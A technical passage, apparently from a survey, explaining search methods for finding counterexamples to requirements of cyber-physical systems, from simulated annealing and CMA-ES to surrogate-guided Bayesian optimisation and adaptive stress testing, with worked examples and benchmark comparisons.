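The simplest way to propose *x*′ is to draw it from a bell curve around *x*, but near the edge of the search space many of these proposals fall outside the permitted ranges. Abbas and colleagues instead used hit-and-run, which picks a random direction, finds how far *x* can move each way before reaching a boundary, and draws a point from that stretch. From (5, 5) in the toy problem, along the same direction as before, *x*₁ can move by up to 5 either way. If the draw lowers *x*₁ by 1, the proposal is (4, 5.5), which scores 5.5, so Δ is 1.5. The search accepts this worse point with probability 0.22 at a temperature of 1, and 0.0025 at a temperature of 0.25.

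If even one input is close to its limit, a line through a space with many dimensions soon reaches a boundary, which shortens the step for every input. Corso and colleagues describe a fix by Aerts and others, who draw the step length separately for each dimension. The same researchers also use annealing to choose how finely to divide the signal in time. An outer search picks the number of time steps, and an inner search looks for the lowest score with that number.

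The temperature is the difficult setting to choose because it has the same units as the score. A temperature of 1 is reasonable when the score is a margin in miles per hour and typical changes are around 1. If the score is a margin in engine revolutions per minute, a typical change might be 150, and at the same temperature exp(−150) is effectively zero. The search then never accepts a worse point and becomes a random downhill walk. If the temperature is far too high, the search accepts nearly everything and wanders with little regard for the score. On a plateau, Δ is always zero, so the search accepts every proposal whatever the temperature.

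Annealing has been the workhorse of several falsification tools, among them S-TaLiRo and ATheNA.

### Stochastic local search

In *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* (2015), Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues at Toyota and Verimag combined local moves, occasional uphill steps and random restarts in a tool named SITAR. SITAR first replaces each continuous range with a grid of values and times. Two signals are neighbours if they differ by one grid step at one control point. A transmission input described by ten numbers has up to 20 neighbours, since each number can go up or down one step.

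The search stores the current signal, the best one so far and a "tabu list" of every signal it has simulated. In each iteration it picks some neighbours at random, skips any on the list, simulates the rest and moves to the one with the lowest score. With a small probability it accepts a worse neighbour. When no neighbour is better, or progress slows, it restarts from a random signal that is not on the list.

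If all the restarts fail, the tool refines the grid and starts again. It can halve every step or add one time in the middle of the largest gap. For example, with control points at 0, 1.1, 5.3, 7.3 and 10 seconds, it would add one at 3.2 seconds. The tester therefore doesn't have to guess how many control points a counterexample needs.

Deshmukh and colleagues compared SITAR with S-TaLiRo on four models. They report one outcome per setting, so the figures below are not success rates.

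| System under test | SITAR | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Mode selection, uneven grid | found after 233 simulations | not found in 1,000 |
| Mode selection, even grid | found after 2,058 | not found in 3,000 |
| Rate detection, starting from two control points | found after 206 | not found in 2,000 |
| Rate detection, eight control points | not tested | found after 17 |
| Engine air control, easiest limit | found after 18 | found after 6 |
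| Engine air control, hardest limit | found after 39 | found after 71 |

The mode-selection model fails only if four of its inputs are below 10 and four others are above 90, on scales from 0 to 100. A random draw has a one in 100 million chance of meeting this condition. The uneven grid raises that chance to one in 65,536 by limiting each of the eight inputs to the values 0, 10, 90 and 100. The researchers argue that engineers can easily supply such values because they know the system's typical operating conditions. S-TaLiRo, which used simulated annealing here, had to search the full ranges.

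On rate detection, the score stopped improving between the fourth and seventh refinements and fell below zero at the eighth. But a tester who happened to start with eight control points would have done better with S-TaLiRo, which then needed only 17 simulations.

The engine model, an early prototype from a Toyota project, is the most realistic of the four and took almost five seconds to simulate one second of driving, so even a difference of a few dozen simulations mattered. On its hardest limit, SITAR took about 2.4 hours and S-TaLiRo 7.4 hours. On the fourth model, which controls the mixture of air and fuel, S-TaLiRo was faster on two of the three limits.

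### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over inputs instead of a single current input, and is designed to shift that distribution towards failures. It comes from rare-event estimation, which aims to estimate the probability of a failure, and S-TaLiRo also offers it as a search method.

With a normal distribution, the method stores a mean *m* and a covariance matrix *C*, which describes how widely each number varies and how the numbers vary together. One iteration draws *N* inputs from the distribution, simulates them all and sorts them by score. It then keeps the best *K*, known as the elite, and refits the distribution to them:

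*m* = (1/*K*) Σ *x*ᵢ

*C* = (1/*K*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *m*)(*x*ᵢ − *m*)ᵀ

Both sums run over the elite only. The refitted distribution is chosen because it has the lowest cross-entropy relative to the elite of any normal distribution, which gives the method its name. Equivalently, it makes the elite as probable as possible.

For the toy problem, start with a mean of (5, 5) and a standard deviation of 3 in each direction, and let the two numbers vary independently. Suppose the first ten draws are these, sorted by score:

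| Input | Score | In the elite? |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 2 | yes |
| (9, 5) | 2 | yes |
| (7, 6) | 3 | yes |
| (5, 1) | 4 | yes |
| (4, 5) | 5 | no |
| (8, 9) | 5 | no |
| (2, 2) | 6 | no |
| (5, 8) | 7 | no |
| (1, 6) | 9 | no |
| (3, 9) | 10 | no |

None is a counterexample. With an elite of four, the new mean is

- (6 + 9 + 7 + 5)/4 = 6.75 for *x*₁
- (4 + 5 + 6 + 1)/4 = 4 for *x*₂.

The elite's *x*₁ values differ from their mean of 6.75 by −0.75, 2.25, 0.25 and −1.75. The average squared difference is 2.19, so the new standard deviation is 1.48. For *x*₂ it is 3.5, and the standard deviation is 1.87. The distribution has moved towards (8, 3) and narrowed. The chance that a single draw is a counterexample has risen from about 2% to about 7%, so the next ten draws have roughly an even chance of including one.

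A smaller elite can spoil the search. If only the best two inputs are used to fit the new distribution, its mean is (7.5, 4.5) and the standard deviation of *x*₂ drops to 0.5, because both inputs happened to have similar values of *x*₂. Each draw still has about a 2% chance of landing in the diamond, and most of the next draws will land above it. After a few more rounds, the distribution may be too narrow to reach the diamond. A common safeguard is to move only part of the way from the old distribution to the new one in each round.

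Two other weaknesses follow from the formulas. If the failures form two separate groups, a single normal distribution may end up centred between them, where the system works correctly. With ten inputs, *C* has 55 distinct entries, which an elite of four or five cannot determine. The tester can either ignore the correlations, as in the example, or run many more simulations per round.

### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also samples from a normal distribution, but it updates the covariance gradually instead of replacing it. It stores the mean *m*, the covariance *C*, a separate step size σ that scales the whole distribution, and two vectors, *p*_σ and *p*_c, that record the recent movement of the mean. One iteration works as follows.

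1. Draw λ directions *y*ᵢ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance *C*, and simulate the inputs *x*ᵢ = *m* + σ*y*ᵢ.
2. Sort them by score and keep the best half or so. Give them positive weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, with the largest weight for the best input. The weighted average of their directions is *y*_w = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ.
3. Move the mean: *m* ← *m* + σ*y*_w.
4. Update the two records of movement:
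   *p*_σ ← (1 − *c*_σ)*p*_σ + √(*c*_σ(2 − *c*_σ)μ_eff) *C*^(−1/2) *y*_w
   *p*_c ← (1 − *c*_c)*p*_c + √(*c*_c(2 − *c*_c)μ_eff) *y*_w
5. Update the covariance:
   *C* ← (1 − *c*₁ − *c*_μ)*C* + *c*₁*p*_c*p*_cᵀ + *c*_μ Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*y*ᵢᵀ
6. Update the step size:
   σ ← σ exp((*c*_σ/*d*_σ)(‖*p*_σ‖/*E* − 1))

The constants *c* are learning rates between 0 and 1, *d*_σ damps the changes in step size, and μ_eff = 1/Σ *w*ᵢ² measures how evenly the weights are spread. *E* is the average length of a vector drawn from a standard normal distribution, roughly √*n*. If the mean has been moving steadily in one direction, *p*_σ is longer than *E* and the step size grows. If successive moves cancel each other out, as happens near a minimum, *p*_σ is shorter than *E* and the step size shrinks.

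The CMA-ES covariance update measures the directions *y*ᵢ from the old mean, while the cross-entropy refit measures the spread around the new one. For the elite of four in the toy problem, the average squared distance in *x*₁ is 5.25 from the old mean and 2.19 from the new one. CMA-ES therefore keeps the sampling distribution wide in the direction in which it is making progress, where the cross-entropy method would narrow it.

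CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by 1,000 changes nothing. It therefore avoids annealing's problem with the units of the temperature. It still needs a score that ranks the inputs usefully, which is why it failed on Ernst and Fejlek's plateau and on their two-part requirement.

Long inputs are another difficulty. For an input of *n* numbers, the usual default for λ is 4 plus 3 ln *n*, rounded down. This gives 10 simulations per iteration for AT1, which has ten numbers, and 18 for the wind turbine, which has 126. A budget of 1,500 simulations therefore allows about 83 iterations on the wind turbine, far too few to learn a covariance matrix with 8,001 distinct entries.

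If the simulator is random, noise can put two inputs with similar scores in the wrong order. *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems* (2026) proposes a variant that spends more measuring time on candidates likely to be hard to rank. On four simulated problems, the variant converged in 98% of runs, and 24% to 65% faster than ordinary CMA-ES with the best fixed measuring time for each problem. The work is about tuning robots rather than finding failures, but a tester with a noisy simulator has the same ranking problem.

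CMA-ES belongs to the family of evolutionary algorithms. Genetic algorithms, which are older, keep a population of inputs, favour those with low scores, and produce new ones by combining two parents and making random changes. If the inputs are signals, a child might take the first ten seconds from one parent and the rest from the other. Corso and colleagues note that these methods are largely heuristic but have worked on very large input spaces, for example in tests of collision avoidance between several aircraft.

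### Settings the tester must choose

All of these methods except random sampling and Hybrid Corner-Random have settings, besides the simulation budget and input format, that can determine whether a search succeeds.

| Method | Settings | What a bad choice does |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder-Mead | starting points, number of restarts | a poor start leads to the nearest dip |
| Line search | how to end each line, when to give up on it | short lines confine the search, and patience on a bad line wastes simulations |
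| Simulated annealing | starting temperature, cooling rate, size of proposals | too hot wanders, too cold only goes downhill |
| Stochastic local search | grid steps, neighbours per move, moves before a restart, restarts, chance of a worse move | a coarse grid can exclude every counterexample, and a fine one takes too long |
| Cross-entropy | starting distribution, samples per round, size of the elite, smoothing | a small elite narrows the distribution too early |
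| CMA-ES | starting mean and step size, sometimes population size and restarts | a small first step searches only nearby |

CMA-ES needs the least tuning, because its learning rates have standard values that depend only on the number of inputs and the population size. Tuning the other methods on a new system takes extra simulations, which a fair comparison should count.

### Comparisons between the methods

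In 2020, Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson compared CMA-ES, Nelder-Mead, SNOBFIT and simulated annealing on the same falsification problems. Ramezani and colleagues report that SNOBFIT came first and Nelder-Mead second. SNOBFIT did as well as or better than Nelder-Mead even when its score was a constant that showed only whether the run had passed, which puts the value of guidance from the score in doubt. Without that guidance, SNOBFIT tended to try extreme values, which led the Chalmers group to study corner points. The group concluded from its later experiments that the choice of optimiser mattered more than the choice between the two scoring rules it had tried.

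In their 2022 study of Bayesian optimisation, Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues then concentrated on 11 requirements that Hybrid Corner-Random could not falsify. Line search succeeded in 64.5% of runs on average, and in every run on four of the requirements. Its results on the others varied widely, with success rates of 30% and 95% on two versions of a transmission requirement that differed only in a time limit. The best surrogate method in the study reached 79.6%, while plain Bayesian optimisation reached 15.9%.

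These experiments are several years old, and newer work rarely compares the classical methods with one another. The methods now appear mainly as baselines and as components of larger tools. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* reprints 2025 competition results in which the best entrant on each of the 21 requirements was a tool that fits a surrogate to its past simulations.

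## Search guided by a surrogate

A surrogate-guided search fits a quick-to-evaluate model, the surrogate, to the results of all its past simulations and uses it to choose the next one. Most direct-search methods discard nearly all their past results. For example, Nelder-Mead keeps only *n* + 1 scores and simulated annealing keeps two, however many simulations they have run. Fitting the surrogate takes computing time, so it is worthwhile mainly when each simulation is slow.

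Some surrogates predict the robustness score directly from the list of input numbers. Others imitate the system under test by predicting its speeds and positions over time, and a program then computes the robustness of the predicted run.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation models the score. Its loop has four steps.

1. Simulate some initial inputs, usually random ones. If any score is negative, stop.
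2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model described below, to all the inputs and scores so far.
3. Use an acquisition function to rate how worthwhile it would be to simulate each untested input, and pick the input with the best rating. This step needs no simulations, so the search can compare thousands of candidates.
4. Simulate the chosen input. If the score is negative, stop. Otherwise add the result to the data and return to step 2.

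A Gaussian process gives every untested input *x* a normal distribution of possible scores, with a mean *m*(*x*) and a variance *s*²(*x*). It assumes that inputs close together have similar scores. A function called the kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*′), states how similar. A common choice is *v* exp(−*d*²/(2ℓ²)), where *d* is the distance between the two inputs, *v* is the variance before any simulation and ℓ sets how far the similarity extends. Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, give the standard formulas:

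*m*(*x*) = **k**(*x*)ᵀ (*K* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ **y**

*s*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**(*x*)ᵀ (*K* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ **k**(*x*)

Here **y** lists the scores so far, with an assumed average subtracted from each. The matrix *K* holds the kernel values between every pair of simulated inputs, and **k**(*x*) holds those between *x* and each simulated input. The noise variance σ² is zero if the simulator always returns the same score for the same input.

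Suppose the assumed average score is 4 with a standard deviation of 3, ℓ is 2, and the only simulation so far scored 1. At a distance of 1 from that simulation's input, the predicted mean is 1.35 and the standard deviation is 1.41. At a distance of 4, they are 3.59 and 2.97, close to the assumed 4 and 3.

### Choosing the next simulation

The best-known acquisition function is expected improvement. If *f*\* is the lowest score so far, an input that scores *f* improves on it by *f*\* − *f*, or by nothing if *f* is higher. The average of that improvement over the predicted distribution is

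EI(*x*) = (*f*\* − *m*) Φ(*z*) + *s* φ(*z*), with *z* = (*f*\* − *m*)/*s*,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density.

This formula suits a search for the lowest possible score. Falsification needs only a negative one, so a tester can instead maximise the probability that the score falls below a target τ, which is

P(*f*(*x*) < τ) = Φ((τ − *m*)/*s*).

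The two can disagree. Suppose the lowest score so far is 1 and the search is comparing two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.5 | 2 |
| Predicted variance | 0.09 | 4 |
| Expected improvement | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Probability of a score below 0 | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Probability of a score below −1 | under 0.001% | 6.7% |

For A, *z* is 1.67 and the expected improvement is 0.5 × 0.952 + 0.3 × 0.099 = 0.51. For B, *z* is −0.5 and the expected improvement is −1 × 0.309 + 2 × 0.352 = 0.40. Maximising expected improvement therefore selects A, which will almost certainly lower the score a little and almost certainly leave it positive. B is more than three times as likely as A to give a negative score, but this advantage comes entirely from its large variance, which may only mean that the search has tested nothing nearby.

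Another common choice, the lower confidence bound, picks the input with the lowest value of *m* − β*s*, so a larger β favours uncertain inputs. In a 2025 paper on Bayesian optimisation, Ramezani and colleagues set β to √(0.125 ln(2*j* + 1)) after *j* simulations. After 100 simulations, β is 0.81 and the rule picks A. From about 250 simulations onwards, it would pick B. Thompson sampling, which has no such setting, draws one random function from the Gaussian process fitted to the data and simulates the input where that function is lowest.

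### Local models and prior knowledge

Plain Bayesian optimisation fits one Gaussian process to the whole search space. With many input variables, a budget of 1,000 simulations leaves most of the space untested, and the predictions are least certain near the edges, where the model extrapolates. Acquisition functions that favour uncertainty then repeatedly select inputs near the edges.

Ramezani and colleagues tested two changes. TuRBO (trust-region Bayesian optimisation) fits its model only inside a box around the best input so far. The box doubles in width after a series of improvements and halves when the improvements stop. Once the box is too small, the search starts a new one.

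The other method, πBO, lets a tester add a belief about where failures lie. It multiplies the acquisition function by π(*x*)^(β\*/*j*), where π is the tester's probability distribution, β\* is the tester's confidence in it and *j* is the iteration number. The exponent shrinks as *j* grows, so a wrong belief gradually loses influence. The researchers chose a distribution that favours the two ends of each input's range, because many benchmark requirements fail there.

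Each method ran 20 times per requirement with up to 1,000 simulations, starting with two random inputs for every number in the list. These results give the average number of simulations per success in brackets. TuRBO used the lower confidence bound.

| Requirement | Input numbers | Plain | πBO | TuRBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, fails at corners | 40 | 100% (13) | 100% (62) | 100% (87) |
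| Transmission variant, fails at corners | 10 | 100% (47) | 100% (83) | 30% (679) |
| Switched system, fails near one corner | 2 | 100% (52) | 100% (16) | 55% (282) |
| Transmission, fails away from the edges | 40 | 0% | 5% (645) | 100% (242) |
| Transmission variant, fails away from the edges | 10 | 0% | 90% (293) | 100% (161) |
| Chain of cars, small failure region | 40 | 0% | 0% | 95% (717) |

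Plain Bayesian optimisation does well when failures are at the edges, for the same reason that it does badly elsewhere. Hybrid Corner-Random falsified 13 requirements in every run. Plain Bayesian optimisation did the same on 11 of these, and TuRBO with the lower confidence bound on six. On the 11 harder requirements, TuRBO did better than plain Bayesian optimisation. A tester who does not know where the failures are could try some corners first and then switch to TuRBO, though the study did not test that combination.

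The wrong belief in πBO did little harm with ten input numbers and a great deal with 40. Ramezani and colleagues attribute this to the global model's own bias towards edges. The formula may provide a further reason if the belief treats the input numbers as independent. Suppose the tester rates the ends of each range four times as likely as the middle and sets β\* to 10. After 100 iterations, the belief still gives an input with every number near an end 4 times the weight of one with every number in the middle if there are ten numbers, and 256 times the weight if there are 40.

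The acquisition functions differed less. Over the 11 hard requirements, TuRBO did best with the lower confidence bound. With Thompson sampling it succeeded in 75.9% of the 220 runs, eight fewer than with the lower confidence bound. With the probability of a score below a target, it succeeded in 75% of runs for a target of −1 and 69.5% for a target of 0. The choice mattered most for the chain of cars in the table, where a target of 0 never succeeded and a target of −1 succeeded in 60% of runs. The lowest score that the researchers found for that requirement was close to −1, which a tester would not know beforehand. A target of −1 can also make the search pass over inputs that score −0.5, although these are counterexamples too.

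### Several requirements at once

A single simulation can be scored against any number of requirements. ConBO-LS (large-scale conjunctive Bayesian optimisation) uses this by joining all of a system's requirements with "and". According to Khandait and colleagues, it uses the dependencies between requirements and concentrates on a subset that looks promising. When it falsifies one requirement, it drops that one and continues with the rest. With only one requirement, it becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

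In the competition, ConBO-LS had 1,500 simulations for each system, or 150 for each of the transmission's ten requirements, while most other tools had 1,500 for each requirement. Each run began with 100 sampled inputs before the surrogate chose any. ConBO-LS found counterexamples to AT2, AT52 and AT53 after 10, 6 and 20 simulations on average, so the surrogate can have contributed little to those results. AT54 is better evidence that the surrogate helps, because ConBO-LS falsified it in six of ten runs, after about 1,000 simulations on average, while uniform random sampling did so in three.

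### BEACON and decision trees

BEACON combines Bayesian optimisation with an idea from CMA-ES. It simulates 20 inputs, takes the best five and computes the mean and standard deviation of each input number across those five. It then searches a box that extends one standard deviation either side of each mean. BEACON fits a Gaussian process inside that box, uses the lower confidence bound to choose 20 more inputs and then computes a new box. After two boxes without improvement, it moves to an unexplored region.

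In the cross-entropy example, the best four of the ten simulated inputs to the toy problem give a box from 5.0 to 8.5 in *x*₁ and from 1.8 to 6.2 in *x*₂. About 12% of this box consists of counterexamples, compared with 2% of the whole square. BEACON measures spread around the new mean and keeps no record of past movement, so its update is closer to the cross-entropy method than to full CMA-ES.

Yancosek and Baheri compared BEACON with plain Bayesian optimisation on five systems, with 150 tests at each budget from 100 to 500 simulations. They report the share of simulations that violated a requirement, which differs from the falsification rate:

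| System | BEACON, 100 | Plain, 100 | BEACON, 500 | Plain, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 75.3% | 52.3% | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| Automatic transmission | 75.2% | 52.5% | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Levitating magnet | 84.7% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 75.1% |
| F-16 | 89.9% | 77.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Air and fuel control | 15.4% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% |

BEACON concentrates on failures sooner, which helps testers who want many counterexamples from few simulations. The results provide little evidence about finding a rare first failure, because even the hardest of these systems failed in about one simulation in seven. The transmission had to keep its engine below 1,400 revolutions per minute, a far stricter limit than the competition's 4,750. The evaluation also lacked a comparison with random sampling.

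Decision trees can also find a promising box. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal, a tool that can fit a regression tree to the scores. The tree repeatedly splits the inputs with tests such as "is *x*₁ above 3.5?", and its prediction for each final group, or leaf, is the average score of the simulations in it. The tests leading to a leaf define a box in the search space. FlexiFal picks a leaf with a negative prediction, or the one closest to zero if there is none, and tries new inputs inside its box. If none of these is a counterexample, it gathers more data and fits the tree again.

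For the ten toy simulations, the tree splits first at *x*₁ = 3.5, then at *x*₂ = 7 and then at *x*₁ = 5.5. The best leaf holds three simulations that scored 2, 2 and 3, and its box covers *x*₁ above 5.5 and *x*₂ below 7. About one random draw in 16 from this box is a counterexample.

A leaf can predict a negative score only if at least one of its simulations was negative, in which case the search already has its counterexample. A search for a first counterexample therefore has to rely on the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero. However, trees take little computation to fit and can represent sudden jumps in the score. In the 2026 competition, FlexiFal's developers set the amount of initial data and the number of random tests by trial and error. This tuning takes simulations that the published counts may leave out.

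### Modelling the system

A surrogate that predicts the score is trained on one number from each simulation, while one that predicts the system's behaviour can be trained on every speed and position in the run, which is more information than a zero-order method receives.

ARIsTEO, a tool for models that take hours to simulate once, wraps an ordinary falsification search in a loop:

1. Run the real model and fit a surrogate to its inputs and outputs.
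2. Search for a counterexample on the surrogate, which is cheap to run.
3. Replay the counterexample on the real model. If the real run also violates the requirement, stop.
4. Otherwise add the real run to the data, refit the surrogate and search again.

In the 2026 competition, ARIsTEO began with a single run of the real model. Its surrogate predicted each output from the last two outputs and two earlier inputs:

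*y*(*t*) = *a*₁*y*(*t* − 1) + *a*₂*y*(*t* − 2) + *b*₁*u*(*t* − 2) + *b*₂*u*(*t* − 3).

The replay in step 3 is essential because the search looks for inputs on which the surrogate violates the requirement, and the surrogate may be wrong about those inputs. A spurious counterexample violates the requirement on the surrogate but not on the real system. In AT1, the counterexample described earlier exceeds 120 miles per hour by 0.2 and the near miss stays under by 0.4, so even a surrogate with an error of only 1%, or 1.2 miles per hour, could misclassify either one. The same error can hide a real failure, so the real system may be unsafe even if the surrogate has no counterexamples. Bayesian optimisation needs no separate replay because it simulates the real system on every input it chooses.

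FReaK, the tool that Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) presented in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, uses a surrogate whose equations are linear. A nonlinear system can become linear if the model tracks extra quantities computed from its state, called observables. Take a system with these update rules:

*x*₁ ← 0.9*x*₁

*x*₂ ← 0.5*x*₂ + *x*₁²

The *x*₁² term makes it nonlinear. If the model also tracks *z* = *x*₁², then *z* ← 0.81*z* and *x*₂ ← 0.5*x*₂ + *z*, so all three rules are linear. For a linear model, a program can compute the set of all states that the permitted inputs can reach. FReaK uses this set to find an input that should violate the STL requirement, then tests that input on the real system.

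Few real systems become exactly linear with a finite number of observables. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) used around 70 in its examples and measured errors of at most a few percent in simulation, but gave no guaranteed bound on the error. Finding the violating input also takes a lot of computation. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to FReaK, identifies this step as the bottleneck. It is an optimisation problem that mixes continuous and yes-or-no variables, and its difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

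### Gradients from the surrogate

The tester knows a surrogate's equations, even if nobody knows the system's. A program can therefore differentiate the predicted score with respect to every input. Suppose a fitted model updates a car's speed at each step by *v* ← 0.9*v* + 0.2*u*, where *u* is the throttle. Starting from rest, the speed after three steps is

0.162*u*₀ + 0.18*u*₁ + 0.2*u*₂.

If the score is 120 minus this speed, its gradient is (−0.162, −0.18, −0.2). Raising any of the three throttle values therefore lowers the predicted score, and the third has the greatest effect. Finding this out doesn't require another simulation of the car, but the slopes come from the surrogate, so they are only as reliable as its fit.

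FlexiFal's second method uses gradients in this way. It trains a neural network to predict the system's state from the starting state, the input signal and the time. It can then apply algorithms designed to find small input changes that fool image classifiers. Several of these algorithms follow the network's gradient. If a replay shows that a counterexample is spurious, FlexiFal forbids that input and searches the same network again without correcting the network's error. ARIsTEO instead refits its surrogate.

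Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, go further with a method named FalConN. It first trains a neural differential equation, in which a network predicts how fast each part of the state is changing. A tester who knows part of the physics can write that part as an ordinary equation and let the network learn the rest. FalConN then searches for a short formula that approximates the network, built from arithmetic, sines, cosines and exponentials. A gradient-based solver uses this formula to choose the whole input signal, with one value every 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, so the tester does not have to pick a few control points. FalConN then tests this input on the real system. If the system does not fail, the method adds the new run to the data and retrains the network from scratch.

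The solver needs a smooth score, so FalConN replaces the minimum of several margins *a*ᵢ with

−(1/*k*) ln(Σ exp(−*ka*ᵢ)).

A larger *k* brings the smooth minimum closer to the true minimum but makes its slopes change more abruptly. Kötz and colleagues set *k* to 2. With two margins of 0.3 each, the smooth minimum is then −0.05, although the true minimum is 0.3. So smoothing can produce a spurious counterexample even if the surrogate is perfect.

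They tested FalConN on a magnet that a neural network keeps floating at a changing reference height. Two requirements say that the magnet must settle soon after each change, with different tolerances, and the last combines three conditions on its height during the first three seconds. Each cell gives the successful runs out of ten and the average number of simulations per success:

| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK | Random sampling |
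|---|---|---|---|
| Settling, tight tolerance | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Settling, looser tolerance | 10 (2.4) | 10 (30.9) | 0 |
| Three conditions | 6 (4.8) | 10 (192.3) | 0 |

The figures for FReaK and random sampling come from reports on competitions that allowed free input formats and up to 1,500 simulations, whereas FalConN stopped after ten. FalConN's low average on the last requirement therefore excludes four runs that had not succeeded by then, and it is unknown how many simulations they would have needed. With the looser tolerance, where both methods always succeeded, the saving is large and easier to trust.

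### Where surrogates mislead

Every surrogate in this section relies on past simulations being representative of untried inputs, which they rarely are when there are many input numbers. Ramezani and colleagues put the practical limit of one standard form of Bayesian optimisation at about ten input numbers. Earlier researchers tried searching a random low-dimensional slice of the space instead. Many points on such a slice fall outside the permitted ranges, and moving them back to the boundary again makes the search test too many edge inputs. There is also no general rule for choosing how many dimensions the slice should have. TuRBO avoids that choice, but it can miss failures far from its current box.

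Discontinuities are a different problem. A Gaussian process with the usual kernels models the score as changing smoothly, but a gear change can make it jump, and a plateau gives the model nothing to learn from. One transmission requirement in the study forbids a particular sequence of five gear phases in 15 seconds. Plain Bayesian optimisation never falsified it, while the best versions of TuRBO did so in 45% of runs. Part-X, another method in the 2026 competition, fits separate models to different parts of the search space, which limits the effect of a jump. FalConN's developers chose the magnet partly because it does not switch between modes, and left systems that do for future work.

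A surrogate can also be misleading if its early data come from the wrong place, as in the switched system that fails near one corner. As Ramezani and colleagues shrank the system's failure region, TuRBO's success rate with a target score of 0 fell from 85% to 70% and then to 0%. Plain Bayesian optimisation still succeeded in every run because it tested the edges, where its uncertainty was high.

ARIsTEO's results on the transmission show that a poor surrogate can be worse than none. In the 2026 competition's free-format division, uniform random sampling falsified AT6b and AT6c in all ten runs, after about 250 and 185 simulations on average. ARIsTEO never falsified either, with up to 1,500 simulations of the real model. A linear formula with such a short memory cannot represent a gearbox that changes gear, which may be why the counterexamples ARIsTEO proposed kept failing on the real model.

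## Methods that use the whole run: tree search, reinforcement learning and language models

ARIsTEO's surrogate learns from every speed and position in a run, but the search still fixes the complete input before each simulation starts. A search can instead choose the input step by step during the simulation, or use the output signals afterwards to decide what to try next. Both approaches use more information from each run than a single score.

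### Choosing disturbances during the run

Suppose the pedestrian at the crosswalk can stand still, walk or run in each of ten half-second steps. That makes 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences, and the number triples with every extra step. A direct search treats each sequence as a separate list of ten numbers. If she reaches the edge of the car's path at the right moment after six steps but then stops, a step-by-step search can keep those six steps and try only the 81 ways of finishing the run.

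Knowing the state also helps the search. The instruction "run at 3.5 seconds" causes a collision only if the car happens to arrive then, but "run when the car is 12 metres away" can work whenever the car arrives. Researchers call a rule that gives a disturbance for each state a policy. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the two drawbacks of optimising a whole input at once are that the search space grows exponentially with the input's length and that the search doesn't use the state.

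Rapidly exploring random trees (RRTs), a method from robot motion planning, build runs step by step. The search picks a random target state, finds the closest state it has already reached, and simulates a short disturbance from there. Repeating this grows a tree of runs that spreads through the state space. The Stanford AI Lab describes an adaptive cruise control study in which an RRT found failures involving complicated movements by the car ahead that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

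An RRT needs access to the simulator's state and a way to measure the distance between two states. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that it is unclear what distance to use when a state has many variables of different types and scales. Some simulators also do not expose their state.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues developed a method that avoids both problems. It looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure, because in many settings some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no driving software could prevent the crash.

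The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state, the current choice and chance. It has three parts:

- The state *s* is everything in the simulator at that moment, including the memory of the system under test.
- The disturbance *x* is what the search chooses at each step, and *p*(*x* | *s*) is how probable that disturbance would be in reality.
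- The reward is ln *p*(*x* | *s*) at each step before the end. At the end, the search receives a bonus *R* if the system failed, or −*d* if it did not, where *d* is the distance by which the run missed a failure.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose a crosswalk run has three steps, and in each the pedestrian walks normally with probability 0.9 or sprints with probability 0.1. Three possible runs then compare as follows:

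| Run | Sum of step rewards | Total if *R* = 10 | Total if *R* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sprint, collision | −2.51 | 7.49 | −2.51 |
| Three sprints, collision | −6.91 | 3.09 | −6.91 |
| No sprint, misses by 2.2 metres | −0.32 | −2.52 | −2.52 |

With a bonus of 10, both collisions rank above the near miss, and the more likely collision ranks first. With no bonus, the near miss would rank above the collision with three sprints. The bonus therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the low probability of a failure.

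#### Searching over random seeds

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program that did not reveal its state, so the search chose only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The simulator used the seed to draw a disturbance, then returned the disturbance's probability density, whether a failure had occurred and the miss distance. Replaying the same seeds from the start reproduces the same simulator state, so the search never has to read or save it.

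The researchers searched over seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each iteration simulates one complete run:

1. Starting at the beginning of the run, pick a seed that the search has already tried at this point, or draw a new one. Repeat at each point until the run leaves the tree.
2. Add the new point to the tree.
3. Finish the run with random seeds.
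4. Add up the rewards and update the average for every choice the search made inside the tree.

Among the seeds already tried at a point, the search picks the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*),

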